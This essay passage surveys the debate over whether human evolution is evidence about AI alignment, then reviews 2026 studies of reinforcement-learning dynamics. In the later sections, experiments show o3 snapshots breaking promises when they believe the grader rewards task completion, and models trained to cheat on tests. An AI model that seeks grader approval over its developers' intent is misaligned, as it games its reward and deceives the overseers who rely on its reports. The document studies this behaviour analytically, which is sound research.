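Other commenters applied Sotala's argument to AI training. One asked why a loss function is any more real than fitness, if "fitness" is only shorthand for whatever traits are spreading at the moment. Each step of training moves the model's settings in whatever direction lowers the loss on the current batch, the small sample of data used at that step, and the next batch may require a different direction. Another commenter said that just as one can describe evolution as optimizing for fitness or for nearly random traits, one can describe developers as optimizing for aligned models or for models that get good metrics on the training data.

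The two cases do differ. As a defender of Sotala repeated, developers don't randomly change the objective during training, and they can calculate a loss for examples the network has never seen.

But the fixed element is a formula applied to data, and "human values" is the developer's name for what they hope that formula will pick out. Sotala used this hoped-for target when he compared such training with selecting humans to care about their offspring. Under his own rule for moths, the target would be named after what the process actually favours, which is any behaviour that scores well on the training examples. The commenter with the fur example similarly said that reinforcement learning for human values will produce whatever is the simplest way to match those values on the training data. If "fitness" is a misleading name for what evolution selected, "human values" may be a misleading name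 for what developers select, and Sotala's optimistic inference depends on that name being accurate.

### The sperm-donation challenge

The remaining dispute was over how far people have departed from maximizing fitness. gwern argued that the gap is enormous and that anyone can check it. Some sperm donors have hundreds of children, and they differ from other men mainly in their unusual urge to have many offspring. A man with two children who could have 200 more is passing up a gain of 10,000%. Another commenter estimated that donating sperm over the internet costs about $125 each time, mostly for shipping, and has a pregnancy rate of about 10% per cycle, or roughly $1,250 per pregnancy. The recipient often pays the shipping.

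gwern stressed that the men who decline can reason about all this. They can predict that if sperm banks lasted for enough millennia, men would gradually be born with a lust for babies and would flock to them. They know what selection would favour and they still don't do it. He added that he would rather not find out by experiment what the condom of human values is.

Sotala replied that sperm banks didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so selection didn't favour donating to them, and no inner optimizer is needed to explain why men don't donate. This explains the gap but doesn't reduce it. It is also what one would expect under the weak version, since the desires suited the old conditions and people who understand the new ones haven't changed their desires to match.

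The figure of 10,000% holds for one man only if most others don't donate sperm. A limited number of women want donated sperm, so men could not all have hundreds of children this way. The challenge is convincing evidence about what an individual wants, but a poor measure of how badly selection did with the species.

### Population as the measure

Jacob Cannell preferred to judge alignment at the level of the species. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023), he gave a typical great ape species a score of 1 for the number of copies of its genes, and humans a score more than 10,000 times higher. If intelligence tended to lead species away from reproduction, he argued, the archaeological record should contain traces of intelligent species that stopped having children and died out, such as intelligent dinosaurs or the ruins of elephant cities. He knew of none. He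 conceded that humans could not be here to ask the question if their own line had failed in this way, but other species' failures could still have left traces.

He also thought it a mistake to judge evolution by individuals. Evolution runs many experiments at once and most of them fail, so we can't judge it by the median man, who never donates sperm, any more than we can judge gradient descent by a half-trained network. In his view, the comparison should focus on the most prolific people. This reasoning applies less well to AI, because a developer who releases a single trained model to the public has to care about how that model behaves everywhere.

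TekhneMakre, another LessWrong user, objected that selection doesn't favour total numbers. Suppose gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more but makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less, as the trees did by shading their neighbours, and gene B does the reverse. Gene A takes over and gene B disappears, even if the species dies out as a result. The same follows from the Price equation, because doubling every individual's fitness doubles both the covariance and the average fitness it is divided by. The predicted change in the trait therefore doesn't depend on whether the population is growing or shrinking.

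Another commenter doubted that relative frequency was the right measure, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would get a perfect score if all ten survivors carried it. Cannell answered that species and groups compete as well. The commenter replied that nearly all selection happens among genes within a population, and that declaring an extreme outcome to have been the goal all along makes misalignment impossible by definition. Cannell denied doing this, saying that extinction would have counted as failure.

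The absence of ruins is weaker evidence than Sotala suggested. One commenter pointed out that ruins would also be absent if intelligence like ours is very rare, or if a species that reaches it usually stops being biological altogether.

One commenter on Sotala's post argued that humans still reproduce mainly because they lack better options, and that mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) would completely break whatever link remains between human behaviour and fitness. Cannell replied that someone who needs speculative technology to support an argument from history has conceded that the history doesn't support it. His reply is fair as an account of the record so far. But the sharp left turn is a prediction about what happens when abilities outgrow their old limits, and a record from before that point can't refute it.

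Whether uploading would count as a failure depends on how one extends the measure. A commenter on Cannell's post observed that the history of life is equally consistent with a reward for copies of DNA molecules, for copies in accurate simulations, or for anything that works like DNA. A future of uploaded minds would score zero on the first measure and might do very well on the others. Cannell said he hoped for some decoupling from genes eventually, since the alternative was "be fruitful and multiply, forever". His critic answered that this hope was itself misalignment with evolution.

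In a dialogue from October 2023, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Cannell also allowed that the comparison with a species breaks down if the first very capable AI suddenly takes over the world. He compared that case to giving one medieval person powerful magic. He put the chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by genetic fitness at between 50% and 90%, and said the same odds for AI would mean a high risk of doom. He instead expected many AI systems, each at least slightly aligned with humanity, whose other aims would largely cancel out.

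### Which claim the evidence supports

gwern and Cannell can both be right, because they were answering different questions. gwern's donors support Soares's claim in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that people don't maximize fitness. Cannell's population figures count against Soares's more controversial claim, that a future would go badly if an AI valued goodness the way people value fitness.

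Soares expected people to answer the claim about AI by arguing that pressures similar to those that made humans nice and fair could perhaps do the same for AI. They would say that an AI also has to fit its thinking into a limited mind and live among others who treat it according to whether they can trust it, and that a kind AI could be allowed some strange interests of its own. He called this wishful thinking about where human niceness comes from, but left the argument for later.

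A commenter on Cannell's post argued that humans show that training on a reward doesn't *necessarily* produce a system that wants that reward. Such a system is still possible, since somebody somewhere probably does want to maximize their fitness. In the commenter's view, people disagree about the probability that a system fails catastrophically when nobody takes special care to align it. The commenter guessed that Soares would say perhaps 90% or more, and estimated about 50% for the kind of training they expected. They thought evolution was too unlike that training to be useful evidence for the number.

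In 2024 a LessWrong user called tailcalled asked why the analogy should focus on humans, since evolution also produced bacteria and trees, and there is arguably more of those than of people. What counts as the product of selection therefore depends on how one weights species and individuals. Cannell's success story has the same difficulty. A commenter who measured success by total body mass found cattle ahead of humans, because people breed cattle for food.

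A critic of tailcalled replied that none of this matters for the modest claim that a system can fail to want what its training rewarded, even when it understands the reward and its own origin. Humans prove that claim whether or not they are the winners of evolution, and the critic knew of no other example. Estimating how often this happens does require choosing which cases to count, and if only creatures that understand fitness qualify, the sample is one species.

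## The wider dispute over the analogy's weight, 2023 to 2026

Seven months before Sotala's post, Quintin Pope had criticized the analogy on different grounds in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He asked why human abilities rose sharply when they did, and did not dispute the definition of fitness. If the cause was specific to evolution, Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its alignment loses its main historical support.

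### Why human abilities jumped

Pope's answer is culture. In most species, he says, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry anything over to the next generation. Humans teach their children, so some of what they learn survives. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in the time evolution makes one. Pope estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn outlives them, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. He thinks brains had long been improving smoothly, but that this mattered little until discoveries could accumulate across generations.

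AI developers have never worked under that handicap. They put most of their computing power into a single large training run, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the learner, and then making one small change to the next learner's design. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's jump for the same reasons, a developer would have to build an inner optimizer whose own objective made no mention of human values, give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a car maker that used landmines as hubcaps, and says other car makers can learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions. Such lopsided designs also don't seem to help performance. One method, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop, and later researchers got about the same performance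 after removing nearly all of that loop.

Pope applies similar reasoning to contraception. The usual argument treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope replies that brains learn throughout life and people today grow up in the modern world, so they are a new training run on different data rather than one trained system meeting new situations. This is right about most of what people learn, but it is less convincing about the innate rewards that guide learning, since babies are still born with a liking for sweet things that selection gave their ancestors.

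Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, replied that earlier animals also passed on what they learned. Many young songbirds learn their songs from adults, for example, and some chimpanzees learn to crack nuts with stones by watching their elders. Pope's account then also has to explain why learning accumulated so fast in only one lineage. If it was because human brains crossed some threshold of ability, the history looks more like the one Soares had in mind.

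The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Pope's standard of evidence. Pope had concluded that if we understand what caused the human jump, and AI development lacks that cause, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts altogether. Mowshowitz thought this rule would exclude nearly all historical comparisons. He also imagined a history in which civilization took millions of years of steady progress and people consciously pursued their genetic fitness. He argued that such a history would make us worry less about AI, so our actual history should make us worry more.

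That is a good argument against the word "no" in Pope's title, but it doesn't refute his reasoning. A history can be evidence until someone finds its cause, and then stop being evidence about systems that lack that cause. Pope's reasoning therefore depends on whether he has found the whole cause and whether AI lacks it. Kulveit's reply casts doubt on the first point. On the second, Mowshowitz pointed to AIs that help with AI research, which Pope himself names as a possible route to very fast progress. Mowshowitz thought this closely resembled people working out how to teach other people. Pope expects it to produce a smaller jump than culture gave humans, because no process would suddenly start running many orders of magnitude faster than the one before. He also expects that developers can experiment along the way. Mowshowitz answered that many copies of a human-level researcher, all thinking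 at machine speed, could well speed up research by orders of magnitude.

Developers have since trained models to produce long chains of thought, text in which a model works through a problem before answering. One LessWrong user asked whether this comes close to meeting Pope's three conditions. Another pointed out that developers can train on the contents of the chain, whereas evolution could not encode an animal's experiences in its genes. The model also retains knowledge from one chain to the next, including whatever it has learned about human values. The same commenter expected developers to eventually give up readable chains, which would remove part of the difference.

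### Dogs, hens and dense supervision

Selective breeding may be a better match for AI training than natural selection is, because a breeder chooses which traits to select for. Zack Davis's dialogue *The Standard Analogy* (2024) sets an optimist, Simplicia, against a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia points out that people have successfully bred loyal dogs and meaty livestock. She would expect dogs bred for both intelligence and friendliness to stay roughly friendly even as they became cleverer than their owners.

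Doomimir answers with breeding experiments that went wrong. Experimenters who selected insects for small populations got insects that ate larvae, when they might have hoped for insects that bred less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop produced aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less.

To illustrate the hen case with invented numbers, suppose a peaceful hen lays 5 eggs a week, and a bully lays 6 but reduces every other hen's laying by 0.3 eggs. In a coop of nine with one bully, the bully lays 6 eggs and the others lay 4.7 each, so a breeder who compares individual hens keeps the bully. Once all nine are bullies, each lays 6 − 8 × 0.3 = 3.6 eggs. A breeder who compared whole coops would have kept the peaceful hens, since nine of them lay 45 eggs and the coop with one bully lays 43.6.

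Simplicia grants that such results surprise a breeder who hasn't thought about what the selection rewards. Doomimir says this is exactly what he has been trying to teach her. But the breeder measured whether hens out-laid their neighbours, and the selection produced hens that did. The experiments show the danger of careless measures, but they offer little support for the claim that a trained system will want something other than what its measure rewards.

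Simplicia's better argument is that a developer can specify much more than natural selection can. Selection acts only on how many copies of a gene are passed on, so the drives it produces depend on accidents of the environment. Machine-learning researchers call such feedback sparse. A developer can instead supply dense supervision by training a network on billions of examples of the output they want for a given input, which leaves far less room for strange drives that happen to satisfy the training objective.

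Doomimir objects that developers then put the network through reinforcement learning. Simplicia isn't worried by a little reinforcement learning, especially as developers often penalize the model for straying far from what it would have produced before that training. She thinks it would be much more dangerous if the model's core abilities came from reinforcement learning. Her argument has become less reassuring since 2024, because the leading companies have greatly expanded this kind of training.

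The two also disagree about how exact the result has to be. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future might require specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals, which means picking one possibility out of about 10<sup>30</sup>, and he thinks present methods might supply a few of those bits. Simplicia suspects that an approximation would keep much of the value. Human evolution can't settle this, because it isn't evidence about how good a future an approximately kind AI would create.

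### Concepts that a model already has

No early human had a concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not simply attach a desire to it. A language model, by contrast, is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can distinguish kind acts from cruel ones before its developers start to shape its conduct. On the optimistic view, developers only need to strengthen the connection between a concept the model already has and its behavior.

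Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine Asterisk, makes the related argument that today's most capable systems learned from text that encodes human values and ways of thinking, and that when they have behaved badly, their motives haven't looked especially alien. Chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps people using them. Even Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a rage at a journalist, resembled a jealous ex-girlfriend.

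Pessimists reply that a model can understand kindness without pursuing it, which is Yudkowsky's old point that contact with reality corrects beliefs but not goals. Training also faces a difficulty that evolution never had, because a model that has a concept of kindness may also have a concept of what its grader will approve of. When graders reward kind answers, both concepts lead to the same answers. Having a concept of kindness makes it easier to train a model to pursue kindness, but the same training could teach it to pursue approval instead.

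Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tested how well direct training for good traits works. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning in realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and its models improved on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien got the same result with a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which improved in subject areas outside its training and held up better against prompts that gave it a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker on the other models they tried, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve. This is the closest AI training comes to Sotala's moth breeder, because developers choose a trait, reward it, and see it spread to new situations, at least in some models. It is hard to tell from the tests whether a model values truthfulness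 or has learned what graders like.

### The 2025 argument over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the analogy to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that anyone who builds a superhuman AI with present methods will cause human extinction. It uses evolution to argue that a mind's final goals need not resemble what shaped it. The philosopher Will MacAskill objected that AI developers have tools evolution lacked, such as the ability to test a model in a wide range of situations before they rely on it. One commenter answered that developers can't test the situations that matter, because they have no safe way to find out what a model would do with a real chance to take over.

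Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended the book in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He agreed that engineers have many tools evolution didn't, but thought those tools very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He also denied that the book infers failure in AI from failure in humans. He wrote that evolution illustrates the more specific point that the link between a training target and the final goals of a much smarter mind is "complex and contingent by default".

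Bensinger then restated the argument without evolution. Training a mind for success tends to give it many internal drives, which balance out to produce whatever behaviour succeeds in training. Today's models show signs of such drives, some of them very strange, even when companies try hard to make the models act like normal people. When developers fix a fault, the drives seem to remain, and his example is safeguards that fail when a user switches to Portuguese.

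This version is easier to test because most of it is about AI. But its opening premise is still the old conclusion in general form, and humans remain its most vivid example. The Portuguese case also has a more mundane explanation, that developers did most of their safety training in English. And if the link is complex and contingent, an AI's goals are hard to predict, which supports the weak version of the argument better than the strong one. MacAskill argued similarly in his answer to Bensinger's reply. He put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1% to 10%, depending on the definition, and asked how anyone could be so confident that all the current alignment work would fall short.

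Collier's review raises a problem for the evolution analogy, though it doesn't discuss the analogy itself. The book argues that AIs will have alien values because developers grow them through training rather than designing them by hand. Collier notes that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would design AIs by hand and expected the AIs' values to change as they rapidly improved themselves. If the conclusion holds either way, it doesn't depend much on the resemblance between training and evolution.

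### What training does to models

By 2026 researchers could look for a mismatch directly in trained models. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

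Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the work. They used documents instead of a prompt because a model that reads an odd claim about its grader in a prompt may disbelieve it or recognize a test.

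The models were snapshots from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was far more sensitive to the grader's apparent preferences. Højmark and colleagues found a similar average rise across 14 coding evaluations when they asked about trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though its size varied between evaluations. Training another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests also raised its average shift towards the grader's preference, from 33 to 86 percentage points.

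These results are better evidence about AI than anything in human history, and they don't follow the human pattern. People mostly ignore the measure that shaped them. The o3 snapshots came to follow theirs more closely, at the expense of what their developers wanted. A model that seeks reward for its own sake would even count as inner-aligned, since its goal matches the outer objective. (The experiment can't tell such a model from one that pleases its grader to protect some other goal, and o3's developers had not yet given these snapshots any safety training.)

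Why would training push a model this way? Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Two papers from the month before took their mathematics from biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, the one that tracked lightness in Sotala's moths. Let *z* be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if not, and let *w* be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of *w* is then 1, and the trait's frequency changes by

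$$\Delta\bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z)$$

Suppose a model breaks promises in 20% of its responses, and an update makes each of those responses 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share rises to 24%.

The researchers tested this on a simple simulated policy with a limited number of actions. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and they varied the correlation between that quality and a separate trait. Under the same reward function, the trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. In Sober's terms, this is selection *of* a trait without selection *for* it. The equation tracked the changes closely, as expected when every term is known exactly.

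The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds the effect of how common a behaviour already is. In different letters, its equation is

$$\Delta \ell = c\,p\,\bar A$$

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the weight the model gives to the behaviour, *c* is a constant of the training method, *p* is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and *Ā* is how many standard deviations those attempts score above the average for the same task. If the behaviour beats its alternatives by *g* standard deviations, *Ā* is (1 − *p*)*g*, because scores above and below the average cancel out. The push is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)*g*. With the same advantage, a behaviour in half of all attempts gets about 25 times the push of one in 1% of attempts. Across 318 training runs, the researchers found that starting frequency and advantage together predicted the effects of reinforcement learning better than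 starting frequency alone did.

Apollo Research predicts that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work everywhere, including seeking reward. This may be because general strategies have more chances to be reinforced. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind has 100 chances to be reinforced, while a strategy that works on all of them has 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick has only 10 chances and the general strategy still has 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion in a toy model, where enough variety makes reward-seeking prevail even if its starting probability is very low.

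Sotala expected a constant target to make an AI more likely than an evolved animal to keep doing what it was selected to do. The prediction about varied training shares his premise that training strengthens whatever it rewards consistently. But when the tasks keep changing, one of the few constants is that a grader scores the result. Doing what the developers intended could be just as general a strategy as seeking reward. It scores just as well while the graders judge correctly, but the reward-seeking model scores higher whenever a grader rewards something the developers didn't want.
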